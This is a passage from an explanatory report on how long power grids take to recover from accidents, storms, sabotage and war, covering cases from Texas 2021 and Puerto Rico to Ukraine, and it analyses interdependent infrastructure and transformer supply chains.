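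| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | About 55 million | 12 for the Portuguese transmission grid, 15.5 for the Spanish | No major loss reported |

A solar storm caused the Québec blackout by disturbing the earth's magnetic field, which drove currents through the ground and into Hydro-Québec's very long lines. These currents disrupted the transformers and distorted the waveform, and within about a minute relays had tripped seven devices that held the voltage steady. The grid collapsed soon afterwards, and overvoltage during the collapse damaged equipment. Most customers still had power again within nine hours, because nearly all of Québec's generation was hydroelectric and the grid could carry the load without the damaged parts. Full repairs took much longer. Hydro-Québec later made the relays less sensitive, accepting some extra stress on the equipment to lower the risk of another blackout.

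The 2003 blackout did little lasting damage but took a long time to end. Nine American nuclear reactors and seven in Ontario shut down, and reactors cannot restart immediately. In Ontario's designs, a build-up of xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, can prevent a restart for about a day and a half. Four other Ontario reactors disconnected from the grid but kept running at low power, so they could supply it again much sooner. Intact equipment makes a quick recovery possible, but the speed also depends on which machines have stopped and how they restart.

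### Cuba's repeated collapses

Cuban crews have repeatedly restarted the national grid since 2024 but have not made it reliable. On 18 October 2024, the Antonio Guiteras power station, which has the country's largest generating unit, failed, shutting down the whole grid and cutting off about 10 million people. The grid collapsed several more times over the next two days while engineers tried to restore it. Most of the supply was back by 22 October. The whole grid collapsed again in November and December 2024 and in March and September 2025. The triggers included a hurricane, further problems at Guiteras and a substation fault in Havana. Each time, most of the country had power again within days.

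But after each restart, the grid was still short of power. Cuba's oil-fired plants are old and break down often, and fuel is scarce. In 2025 the evening shortfall commonly exceeded 1,500 megawatts, against a peak demand of a little over 3,000, and operators cut off districts in rotation. So little capacity is running that one large unit may supply a tenth of the total, and if it fails suddenly, the grid's frequency can fall faster than load shedding can stop it. Cuba also has no connection to another country's grid, so every total collapse requires a black start.

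Whether Cuba's grid collapses count as recoverable depends on the baseline. Each was recoverable if "normal" means the rationed supply of the day before. Measured against service before the shortages, the recovery curve never returns to 1, and the loss has lasted long enough to count as multi-year harm. The pre-shortage baseline seems right for judging the country's condition, because regular power cuts continue after each restart. Restarts may also worsen the shortage, since repeated cooling and heating wears out old boilers and turbines.

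### From accidents to deliberate attack

Nobody intended these blackouts or tried to prolong them. Once the Iberian grid was dead, the overvoltage that had brought it down was gone, and crews could work undisturbed with live grids still available across the border. A deliberate attacker could interfere again during the restart, when islands are small and much easier to destabilize than a national grid.

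Past recovery times are therefore a weak guide to recovery under attack. Suppose each restart attempt takes 16 hours and independently succeeds with probability p. The expected recovery time is then 16/p, which is 32 hours if half of attempts succeed and 160 hours if one in ten does. Accidental failures may roughly fit this model, and better testing raises p. An attacker who learns from each attempt would lower p over time, as would batteries running flat. Cuba offers some evidence about repeated collapse, but its collapses involved worn-out plants and hurricanes, which do not adapt to repair crews' actions as an attacker can.

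The accidents are also little guide to what would happen if protection failed, because in all of them the relays disconnected most machines in time. The outages that hackers have caused so far ended within hours. If an attack destroyed large transformers, recovery would depend on how fast factories could build replacements, not on how fast operators could restart the grid. If the equipment survived, attackers would have to keep interrupting the restart for about a year before the loss of supply became irrecoverable harm, and no past blackout shows whether anyone could do that.

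## How failures in gas, communications and water lengthen a blackout

Crews who restart a grid need fuel, telephones and water, and the companies that supply these need electricity. Batteries and stored fuel keep these services running for a few hours. In a longer blackout these reserves run out, and the crews gradually lose the services they need to restore power.

### Dependence and interdependence

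Two systems are interdependent only if each needs the other to work. A hospital and the grid are not interdependent, because the grid can run without the hospital. Gas and electricity are interdependent where power stations burn gas and the gas wells, processing plants and pipelines run on electricity.

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, set out four types, and Penn State World Campus reprints their examples in a course on health-care systems:

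- Physical: each system needs something the other produces. A coal-fired power station needs the coal that a railway delivers, and the railway needs electricity.
- Cyber: a system needs information that travels over data networks. Grid operators, for instance, read and control distant substations by computer.
- Geographic: the systems stand so close together that one event can damage them all. The example is a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge.
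- Logical: the connection runs through something else, often human decisions. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers on to the roads, which then clog up.

The article defines interdependency as a "bidirectional relationship", as Petit and Lewis (2015) quote it, but two of these examples don't fit that definition. The cable under the bridge does not need the power line, so a flood that destroys both is a shared cause. Traffic jams do not make petrol cheap, so that dependence runs only one way. CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in a wiki on protecting infrastructure, says that mutual dependency "seldom occurs". Gas and electricity in Texas do depend on each other, and this has been expensive.

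### Texas, February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that carries about 90 per cent of the state's load and can import only some 1,200 megawatts from its neighbours. An arctic front reached Texas in February 2021. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, led the official inquiry. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 died.

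The cold froze wells and processing plants, and Texas gas production fell to 70 per cent below its January average. It also froze power stations, and others ran short of gas. To save the grid, ERCOT ordered local utilities to cut off customers, which they did one circuit at a time. The utilities had lists of critical customers to keep connected, such as hospitals, but most of the gas sites the inquiry surveyed were not on them. Some of those sites therefore lost power and produced less gas, which left power stations even shorter of fuel.

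ERCOT had not anticipated this, although something similar had happened on a smaller scale ten years earlier. In the cold spell of February 2011, power cuts, frozen wells and icy roads were the three main causes of lost gas production.

The loop made the shortage worse but did not start it. Freezing and other weather problems accounted for 58 per cent of the fall in gas production across Texas and the neighbouring states, and loss of power accounted for 23.5 per cent. Storm damage to power lines caused some of that loss of power, and the investigators could not separate it from the deliberate cuts. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60 per cent had failed or lost output before ERCOT cut off any customers.

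Broken pipes and power cuts also lowered water pressure, and authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water. The city of Denton lost its gas supply, so it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. A long water shortage could in turn affect the grid, because steam-driven power stations need water for their boilers and usually for cooling.

### How close the grid came to collapse

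ERCOT ordered a first cut of 1,000 megawatts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, but power stations kept failing faster than the cuts took effect. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on relays at many stations. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 megawatts would have disconnected, more than a quarter of the generation then running, and the whole grid might have shut down. Larger cuts brought the frequency back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

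Subtracting that from nine minutes gives the well-known figure, which ABC News (2021) took from ERCOT officials, that Texas was 4 minutes and 37 seconds from a complete blackout. This figure measures the time left on the relays, but the danger can also be measured by frequency. The frequency fell to a low of 59.304 hertz, just above the 59.3 hertz at which automatic load shedding would have disconnected another 5 per cent of demand. The investigators thought the resulting surge in voltage or frequency might have tripped more power stations.

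If the grid had collapsed at 1:45, when the frequency was falling fast, a black start would have begun with four of ERCOT's 28 black-start units out of action and two able to run only at reduced output. All 28 used gas as their main fuel, and 23 of them failed, would not start or lost output at some point during the event. Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) counts power plants instead, and reports that six of the 13 that ERCOT paid to be ready had outages, lasting from 4 to 127 hours. Two of the six had alternate generators, which also failed.

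### How long a restart might have taken

Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, gave progressively shorter estimates of how long a total blackout would have lasted. On 17 February he said that blackouts "could have occurred for months", according to The Texas Tribune (2021). Later that month he estimated "weeks, if not months" in testimony, S&P Global reported. By 11 March, Magness (2021) wrote of "several days or weeks" in *Senate Energy Committee Hearing on Resiliency*, including time to repair damage to the grid. ERCOT's *Black Start* (2025) gives nearly the same range, "multiple days to weeks", for restarting the entire region.

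Neither of the last two documents contains a calculation. Magness was also defending an order that had left millions of people in the cold, so he had a motive to stress how bad the alternative was. The claim of "months" deserves little weight, since ERCOT dropped it.

Losing the gas supply could stretch a blackout to weeks. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) found that most Texas gas production and processing relies on grid power and that few sites have a backup. In a total blackout the gas supply could shrink to little or nothing, and the black-start stations, which are needed to restart the grid, would have to use stored gas or burn oil kept on site. Most have at least three days' worth of oil, but one operator needs 7 to 20 days to get more. If that operator ordered oil as the blackout began and used up its stock in three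 days, its station could stand idle for 4 to 17 days.

Some stations might not get even three days out of their oil, because they must start on gas before they can switch or need outside electricity to start on oil. Many of the gas and power companies in the study also did not know whom to call at each other's offices in an emergency, and the online systems that stations use to book gas may be down in a blackout. The study also recommended checking how cold affects the backup batteries on key communication links.

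Texas has since required utilities to know which gas sites are important, but a long list is little help in deciding which to restore first. One transmission company's list grew from about 200 facilities to more than 2,000 after the storm. Another company told the study team that it did not know which facilities should come first two hours or a day into a restart. The study's recommendations are voluntary. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended the work to the two larger American grids.

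### What a loop does that a one-way dependence does not

Suppose that crews can restart a grid in 20 hours if their telephones work. The telephone masts have batteries for 8 hours, and without telephones the crews work at half speed. They do 8 hours' worth of work before the batteries run flat. The other 12 hours' worth then takes 24 hours, so the restart takes 32 hours in all. In general,

T = B + (W − B)/s = 8 + 12/0.5 = 32 hours

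where W is the time the work takes with telephones, B is the battery life and s is the relative speed of work without telephones.

The restart would take at most 40 hours, even if the telephones failed in the first minute. The example assumes that the telephones affect the pace of the work, but that the progress of the work does not affect the telephones.

Now suppose that the restart relies on one gas-fired station with 24 hours of fuel on site, enough for a 20-hour restart. In the 32-hour version, the fuel runs out at hour 24, when the crews have done 16 of the 20 hours of work. If the pipeline's compressors, which push gas along it, have their own engines, new gas arrives and the restart still ends at hour 32. But if the compressors need grid power and nobody has reconnected them yet, the station gets no gas and stops. The districts it was supplying lose power again, and the crews must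 start again with flat batteries and no fuel.

So a one-way dependence slows a restart, while a mutual dependence can stop it until outside help arrives. The best protection is to reconnect the gas compressors early, because each restored district can then bring in more fuel for the restart. ERCOT has a group of grid and pipeline companies that plans how to get electricity to the gas facilities supplying black-start stations.

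A loop can also enlarge a shortage on a grid that is still running. Let k be the generation lost through the gas supply for each megawatt already lost. The first loss causes a second one k times as large, which causes a third, and the total is the original loss multiplied by

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. With a one-way dependence k is zero. If k is 0.5 the loop doubles the loss, and at 1 or above the losses grow until nothing is left to fail.

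The Texas figures allow a rough estimate of k. Gas supply problems caused 27.3 per cent of generating outages, and loss of power caused 23.5 per cent of the fall in gas production. If fuel problems rose in proportion to lost gas production, k was about 0.06 (0.273 × 0.235), and the loop added about 7 per cent to the original loss. The true figure was probably lower, because storm-damaged lines would have cut off some gas sites anyway. The estimate does not apply to a total blackout, because every gas site without its own generator would stop at once.

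### Models of coupled networks

The best-known theory of such loops comes from physics. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) describes two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node (a station or computer) has random links within its own network and depends on one partner in the other.

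The cascade starts when some nodes in the first network fail at random, which makes their partners in the second network fail too. By assumption, a node works only while it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network, so any node that these losses cut off also fails, as does its partner. This cuts off more nodes in the second network, and the failures pass back and forth until no more nodes fail.

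Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, a the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For simple random networks the results are

P = p(1 − e^(−aP)) for a single network

P = p(1 − e^(−aP))² for two coupled networks

The second equation has a square because a node must belong to the main cluster in both networks. The square also changes how the system fails. When P is small, the right-hand side of the first equation is roughly apP, so the working cluster in a single network can shrink smoothly towards zero. The right-hand side of the second is roughly a²pP², which is much smaller than P, so a small working cluster cannot sustain itself.

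With four links per node, a coupled system that loses 35 per cent of its nodes at random is left with 46 per cent working. If it loses 39 per cent, none are left working. A single network that lost 39 per cent would keep 54 per cent working, and would fail completely only after losing 75 per cent. Highly connected hubs make a single network robust to random failures, but they help less in a coupled system because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, also contrasts gradual failure in isolated networks with abrupt collapse in coupled ones.

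The assumptions are severe, however. Nodes have no backup, and a section of grid that separates from the main cluster always fails. In 2003, most of New England kept its power after such a separation. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin relaxed the first assumption in 2010 by letting some nodes work without a partner, as a gas site with its own generator can. When enough nodes can do this, the collapse becomes gradual again. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) gives nodes several suppliers instead of one.

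More realistic physics can reverse the result. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with models in which electricity flows and overloads lines as it does in a real grid. In all but the most extreme of their cases, closer coupling between the grid and its communications made the grid less vulnerable, because it let operators respond during the cascade. Planners should therefore check whether an abrupt collapse is possible, but they should not treat the 39 per cent threshold as a property of any real grid. The original model also does not represent time or repairs, so it cannot show how long a blackout would last.

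### From days to weeks, and from weeks to years

Because electricity, gas, communications and water systems depend on one another, a blackout of days could plausibly become one of weeks, at least on an isolated grid that relies on gas. The evidence is indirect: ERCOT's own estimate, a black-start plant that was out for more than five days, and oil supplies that last three days but can take 20 to refill. Observed restarts suggest shorter blackouts. Telephones and black-start units both failed in Iberia in 2025, but the two transmission networks were back within sixteen hours, with help from France and Morocco. It is sensible to plan for a blackout of weeks in Texas, but most blackouts should end much sooner.

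There is far less support for the claim that these failures could extend a blackout from weeks to years. A stalled restart mostly lacks diesel, batteries, portable generators and people, all of which trucks can bring from places that still have power. Help would arrive much more slowly if the blackout covered most of a continent, or if an attacker kept interrupting deliveries. Even then, the missing goods would be ordinary ones that many suppliers can make, so it is hard to see what would delay a restart for years while the grid's own equipment was intact.

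People may suffer permanent harm long before that. In Iraq in 1991, bombing of the grid stopped water pumps and sewage works, and disease spread. In a year-long outage, a lack of food and water could drive away or kill the workers needed for repairs. Interdependence is most likely to add years to a blackout where equipment has been destroyed, because the factories, railways and ports that would supply replacements also need electricity.

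## Grids damaged by storms, sabotage and war

When a storm or an attack destroys grid equipment, service returns unevenly and long before repairs are complete. Crews start with hospitals and the lines that serve the most people, so after the same storm one customer may have power within days while another may wait most of a year.

### Berlin, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned high-voltage cables where they crossed a canal in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power in freezing weather, and many also lost heating. A letter in the name of a far-left group, the Vulkangruppe, claimed responsibility. The grid company, Stromnetz Berlin, reconnected several thousand households within about a day and the last on 7 January, a little over four days after the fire. It used temporary connections and left the permanent repair for later.

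The district had several cables, but they ran side by side over the same crossing, so one fire burned them all. Meeting the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep working after any single component fails, is little help against such damage. Recovery still took only days because the rest of the German grid was intact, suppliers stock this kind of cable, and nobody attacked the crews. Joining high-voltage cables is slow, skilled work, and it caused most of the delay.

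### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to all of the island's roughly 1.5 million electricity customers. Most power stations came through in better condition than the network. The wind brought down lines and poles across the island, including the lines that carry power over the mountains from the large stations on the south coast to San Juan in the north.

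Some hospitals had grid power within days. About 5 per cent of customers had it after two weeks, 55 per cent at the end of December and 93 per cent by mid-March. On 14 August 2018, almost eleven months after the storm, the public utility PREPA announced that it had reconnected nearly everyone. If service rose steadily between these dates, customers lost as much service as they would have in a total outage of about 100 days, more than 250 times the figure for Spain in 2025.

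Wind damage was only part of the reason Puerto Rico took so long to restore power after Hurricane Maria. PREPA, the island's power utility, had entered bankruptcy proceedings in July 2017 and had few spare parts. American utilities normally lend each other crews after a hurricane, but PREPA did not ask for that help until the end of October. It instead hired Whitefish Energy, a Montana company that had two full-time employees when the storm struck, and then cancelled the contract amid a scandal. Poles, cable and heavy vehicles also had to come by sea.

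Puerto Rico's grid was still far from fully repaired in 2025. In 2020 the US government set aside about $10 billion to rebuild it, but Hurricane Fiona blacked out the whole island again in September 2022, and further island-wide blackouts followed on 31 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. Hurricane Maria's harm to the electricity supply was recoverable, though only just, while the harm to the grid's capacity and safety margin was multi-year.

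The government at first counted 64 deaths. Researchers who looked for excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, found many more:

| Study | Method | Period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Lozada and Howard (2018) | Comparison of death records with earlier years | September to December 2017 | 1,139 |
| George Washington University (2018) | Death records, adjusted for people who left the island | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |
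| Kishore and colleagues (2018) | Survey of 3,299 households | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |

The survey's range is wide because the households reported only a few dozen deaths, which the researchers scaled up to the whole population. The George Washington figure is the best supported because it is based on death records and accounts for the many people who had left, whose absence would otherwise make the death toll look too low. The government adopted it as the official count.

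None of these figures measures deaths from lost electricity alone. But many of the people who died had survived the storm itself. By the end of the year, the surveyed households had gone without power for an average of 84 days, and they attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

### Iraq after the bombing of 1991

Iraq had about 9,500 megawatts of generating capacity in 1990, nearly twice its peak demand. The American-led coalition bombed the country for six weeks from 17 January 1991. Two outside research teams then studied the consequences. The Harvard Study Team visited in the spring, and the larger International Study Team surveyed households and power stations across the country in August and September.

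Estimates of how much of the system survived differ. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* found that the bombing had damaged about 88 per cent of generating capacity or cut it off from the grid. The Harvard team reported that only two of 20 power stations were still working at the end of the war, generating less than 4 per cent of pre-war output. Both may be right, because a station that survived the bombing could still be idle if it lacked fuel, a usable power line or an operator willing to run it.

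Some power returned to Baghdad within weeks. By one reported figure, generation was at 20 to 25 per cent of its pre-war level after four months. By late summer, according to the International Study Team, it had reached about two-thirds of the 1990 peak. That output was only a little over a third of installed capacity, so a percentage given without its baseline can misstate the recovery by a factor of almost two.

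Iraqi engineers made the early progress by stripping parts from wrecked units to repair others. That method cannot restore a whole system, because each repaired unit uses up another. UN sanctions, in force since August 1990, blocked or delayed imports of new parts for years. By early 2003 Iraq could generate about 4,400 megawatts, still less than half its capacity before the bombing. With money and unrestricted imports, the repair would probably have taken a few years.

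Estimates of the deaths vary even more than in Puerto Rico. The Harvard team projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year from the delayed effects of the crisis. Ascherio and colleagues (1992) used the International Study Team's survey to estimate about 46,900 excess deaths among young children between January and August 1991. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte later estimated that worsened health conditions killed about 111,000 people of all ages that year. The survey deserves more weight than the Harvard projection because it recorded deaths that had already happened. But the loss of electricity, and of the water and sewage services that relied on it, was one cause among several. Sanctions also cut food and medicine, and the government crushed uprisings in the north and south, where child mortality rose most.

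### The longer record of bombing

Air forces have attacked electrical systems since the Second World War, usually hoping for a quick political result. Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force officer, found in *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994) that the attacks seldom produced one. Civilian blackouts did not make governments give in, and armed forces had their own generators. Griffith concluded that such attacks made sense mainly for reducing arms production in a long war, against a country that made its own weapons and got no outside help.

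In June 1952 American aircraft knocked out about 90 per cent of North Korea's generating capacity, but the armistice was not signed for another thirteen months. Bombing also disabled most of North Vietnam's central power system, but the country got by on some 2,000 diesel generators, many of them from its allies. Because the system was small, foreign suppliers could replace its output faster than bombers could reduce it.

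Griffith studied whether bombing achieved its military and political aims, so the study is better evidence about surrender than about recovery times. A government can refuse to surrender even while its people go without power for years. The study also predates the campaign that provides the best evidence on repairing a grid while attacks continue.

### Ukraine's grid since 2022

Hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine for a few hours in 2015 and 2016. Since October 2022 Russia has attacked the grid with missiles and drones, and the damage has lasted much longer. Before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine had roughly 38 gigawatts of dispatchable capacity (generation that operators can call on when needed), according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). It lost 19 gigawatts in the first year of the invasion. Nearly 6 of those were at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant,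 which Russia captured.

In the first winter Russia mainly attacked substations. On 23 November 2022 all the nuclear plants still in Ukrainian hands disconnected and most of the country lost power, but crews restored the greater part of the supply within days, and Ukraine was exporting electricity again by April 2023. In spring 2024 Russia turned to the power stations themselves, which are much slower to repair. Capacity has since fallen in each season of heavy attack and recovered partly in between:

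| Time | Capacity (gigawatts) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 38 | |
| After the first year | 19 | Occupation and damage |
| After spring 2024 | 12 | Concentrated strikes on power stations |
| Before winter 2024/25 | About 15 | Repair of 3 gigawatts |
| October 2025 (expected) | 17.6 | Further repairs and new plants |
| January 2026 | About 11 | Winter strikes |
| August 2026 | 12 | Repairs, largely offset by new damage |

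The figures up to October 2025 come from the IEA, the one for January from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026), and the last from Aris's *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* (2026). They may not all cover exactly the same plants. Aris also gives a pre-war capacity of just under 60 gigawatts, which probably includes wind, solar and old units that could no longer run. On that baseline, Ukraine had lost 80 per cent of its capacity by August 2026, compared with 68 per cent on the IEA's. The IEA's baseline is the better guide to supply on a winter evening, when demand can reach 18 gigawatts and solar panels produce nothing.

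By the summer of 2025 the repairs had gone well enough for Ukraine to become a net exporter of electricity. In September it sold 635 gigawatt-hours abroad, its highest monthly figure since the invasion. That month 19 drones severely damaged the Trypilska power station, which crews had recently rebuilt after its destruction in spring 2024. Heavier attacks followed in October, and exports stopped on 11 November.

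### The winter of 2025/26

Over the following winter, strikes damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than half of what had been available before the winter began, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026), a study by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. Almost every non-nuclear power station suffered some damage. In the worst periods, some customers went more than 24 hours without power. On 31 January a cascade of failures spread across seven regions and into Moldova.

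Kyiv fared especially badly because large combined heat and power plants supply both its electricity and much of its heating. On several occasions about 6,000 of the city's roughly 11,000 apartment blocks, home to about 2 million people, had no heat for days. Restoring electricity did not always restore heat, because building staff had drained the radiators to prevent freezing, and old pipes often burst when refilled. In early February an attack destroyed the Darnytska plant, cutting off heat to about 1,100 blocks. That loss is at most multi-year in this report's terms, because the plant can be replaced, though OSW describes it as permanent.

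By January 2026 Ukraine had used up its spare transformers. Some equipment takes as long as a year to make, so crews who installed a spare that month might not get another before the next winter. The Kyiv Independent reports that more than 40 countries sent transformers, generators and other equipment, and allies raised 602.5 million euros for repairs and supplies.

Emergency imports filled part of the gap, covering about a fifth of consumption over the winter. They tripled from 415 gigawatt-hours in November to 1,260 in February, when the flow averaged about 1.9 gigawatts over lines that could carry 2.45. Ukraine could import this much because it had connected its grid to the rest of Europe's in March 2022. Its dependence on imports gave its neighbours leverage. Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop exporting power unless Russian oil flowed through Ukraine again, though neither did. Imports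 arrive in the west, while many of the worst shortages are in the east, and damage to the lines between them can stop imported power from getting there.

More than 14,000 workers carried out repairs. In April the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that Ukraine had already rebuilt 4 of the 9 gigawatts it had lost, but OSW describes 4 gigawatts as the repair target for the following winter. Some of the repairs Shmyhal counted predated January, and some may have been temporary. Capacity in August was only about 1 gigawatt higher than in January.

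Still, from mid-March there were days without any restrictions on household supply, and by the end of the month Ukraine had resumed small electricity exports. OSW concludes that Russia again failed to paralyse the system but weakened it significantly. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that Ukraine avoided a collapse but remains highly vulnerable. The reactors kept running, imports helped, and operators cut off districts in rotation so that the shortage did not bring down the whole grid. Drones carry too little explosive to destroy most large facilities, and crews can usually repair drone damage within hours. The lasting damage comes from ballistic missiles, which Ukraine has few interceptors to stop.

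### Autumn 2026

The attacks intensified again at the end of the summer. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector between September and 21 November (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). The largest attack of the year came on 3 November, when Russia launched 289 drones and 76 missiles and halted three thermal power stations (Culverwell, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*, 2026). Three of the drones were aimed at a substation that the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant needs for stable operation, and even an undamaged reactor cannot supply the grid if it has no way to send its power out.

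Russia has also begun to attack high-voltage lines directly, according to the grid operator Ukrenergo. Olena Pavlenko of the Ukrainian energy think-tank DiXi Group told AFP in October that most of Kyiv's heat and power plants are probably destroyed again (*Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*, Hürriyet Daily News). The plants date from the 1970s and 1980s, and replacement parts are running out.

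Crews continue to reconnect people quickly. The energy company DTEK restored power to more than 900,000 homes in one week around the start of September, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Now on the 1,657th day*. That figure reflects both the crews' hard work and the number of homes that had lost power, and strikes may cut off the same homes again. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country* that parts of the country had all-day blackouts by mid-November, and most regions had scheduled cuts.

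DiXi Group expects the shortage to last until the end of March 2027 even without major new strikes. Unmet demand could reach 5.25 terawatt-hours, or 11 to 12 per cent of what users need, and the gap at peak times could reach 6.7 gigawatts, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026). Over a four-month winter, that would be as much lost service as a total outage of about two weeks. The weather or further attacks could change this forecast considerably.

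### What decides the recovery time

The amount of damage to a grid is a poor predictor of how long recovery takes. Puerto Rico kept most of its power stations but took eleven months to reconnect its last customers. Iraq lost nearly all its output in six weeks and regained two-thirds of its previous peak within about half a year, but sanctions kept the country short of power for more than a decade.

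Spare parts matter most once crews have finished the easy repairs. Berlin needed ordinary cable, while Kyiv needs parts for machines about half a century old. Crews can speed up the early recovery by stripping parts from one wrecked machine to repair another, so later progress may be slower than the first few months suggest. When the damage consists of thousands of small breaks, as in Puerto Rico, a shortage of crews slows repairs more than a shortage of parts, because each break needs people on site.

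Outside help can relieve both shortages, and it may explain more of the difference between Iraq and Ukraine than the bombing does. Ukraine has received imported power, donated transformers and foreign money throughout the war, while Iraq was under sanctions. But help has to arrive early, and it depends on willing neighbours with intact grids. An attack that damaged many countries at once could make such help unavailable.

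### Repeated attack

A grid that an attacker strikes only once is at its weakest just after the blow. If it has enough spare capacity, customers may barely notice, as when gunmen damaged transformers at the Metcalf substation in California in 2013. From then on, every repair brings the end nearer. Under repeated attack, repairs have to outpace new damage before recovery can even begin. If D is the capacity already lost, r the capacity that crews restore each month and d the capacity that new attacks destroy each month, recovery takes

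T = D / (r − d)

months, provided r is greater than d. Suppose a country has lost 9 gigawatts and can restore 1.5 a month. If the attacks stop, it recovers in six months. If they destroy another 1 gigawatt a month, it needs eighteen. At 1.5 gigawatts a month it never recovers while the campaign lasts, even though its crews work just as hard and every single repair succeeds.

The real situation is worse than the formula, because r does not stay constant. If an attacker destroys the transformer at one site three times, replacing it uses up three spares. Air-raid alerts can stop work for hours, and by November 2026 repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews had finished repairing it, according to *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026). As in Cuba, repeated interruptions also wear out machines, even those that no missile has hit. An attacker can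 also choose when to strike. OSW warned in the spring that Russia might wait until autumn to hit the repaired plants, leaving no time to restore them before winter.

Owners must then decide whether rebuilding a large plant is worthwhile, as Trypilska's did. Ukraine is adding many small generators across the country so that each attack destroys less capacity. These help, but Pavlenko thinks they cannot meet Kyiv's needs.

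Repeated attacks can make damage that crews would otherwise repair in months last for years. The harm has not become permanent in Ukraine, where capacity rose whenever the strikes eased. The World Bank estimates the long-term cost of restoring the energy sector at about $91 billion, which Ukraine and its allies could pay over time. The date when repairs can be finished depends mainly on when Russia stops its attacks.

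| Case | Damage | First partial service | Last customer reconnected | Full repair | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2026 | Cables at one canal crossing | Within about a day | Just over 4 days | After the temporary connections | No known study |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Lines and poles across the island | Days for some hospitals, two weeks for 5 per cent of customers | Almost 11 months | Not by 2025 | 1,139 to 4,645 in the main estimates, with 2,975 the best supported |
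| Iraq, 1991 | About 88 per cent of generating capacity damaged or cut off | Weeks, in Baghdad | No clear date, as shortages continued | Not by 2003 | About 46,900 young children by August 1991, from several causes |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | 26 of 38 gigawatts lost or occupied by mid-2024, and about 9 damaged or destroyed in winter 2025/26 | Usually hours to days after each strike | No final date, as attacks continue | None in sight | No reliable separate count for lost power |

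## The loss of large power transformers

Ukraine's repair crews had used up their spare transformers by January 2026. Any country would struggle to replace the largest ones quickly, because factories build them to order and buyers now wait two years or more. But electricity can return before the replacements arrive, and people who overlook this have made some very alarming claims about attacks on the grid.

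A large power transformer is one rated at 100 megavolt-amperes or more, enough to supply a small city. High-voltage units make up less than 3 per cent of US transformers but carry 60 to 70 per cent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*.

### Why these machines are slow to build

A transformer consists mainly of two copper coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core back and forth, and the changing field produces a voltage in the other. The voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns:

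V₂/V₁ = N₂/N₁

A transformer that raises 20 kilovolts to 345 needs about seventeen times as many turns on its high-voltage side as on its low-voltage side. Operators can adjust the ratio by several per cent, but not enough for the same transformer to serve a 500-kilovolt line.

Utilities also specify the size, cooling and several electrical properties to suit one site. As a result, manufacturers build only about 1.3 large units per design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a set of slides from the US Department of Energy. At that rate, a country that lost 100 large transformers at random would need nearly 80 designs to replace them exactly.

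The core requires grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals let it magnetise easily in one direction and waste less energy as heat. The United States has only one producer of this steel. Since the country put duties on imported steel in 2018, manufacturers have increasingly bought finished cores, which avoid those duties, from Canada and Mexico, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Based on average quantities in Yao and Dvorkin's *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026), a 300-megavolt-ampere transformer needs about 310 tons of steel and 20 tons of copper. Yao and Dvorkin expect copper to be the first material to run short, from 2027.

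Much of the assembly is skilled handwork. Workers wind the coils, insulate them with paper and dry them under vacuum, because moisture ruins the insulation. Then they lower the core and coils into a steel tank, fill it with oil and test the transformer well above its normal voltage. A unit that fails may take months to rebuild. A missing part can also delay the order. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports that bushings, the insulated terminals through which current enters and leaves the tank, had two-year lead times in September 2026.

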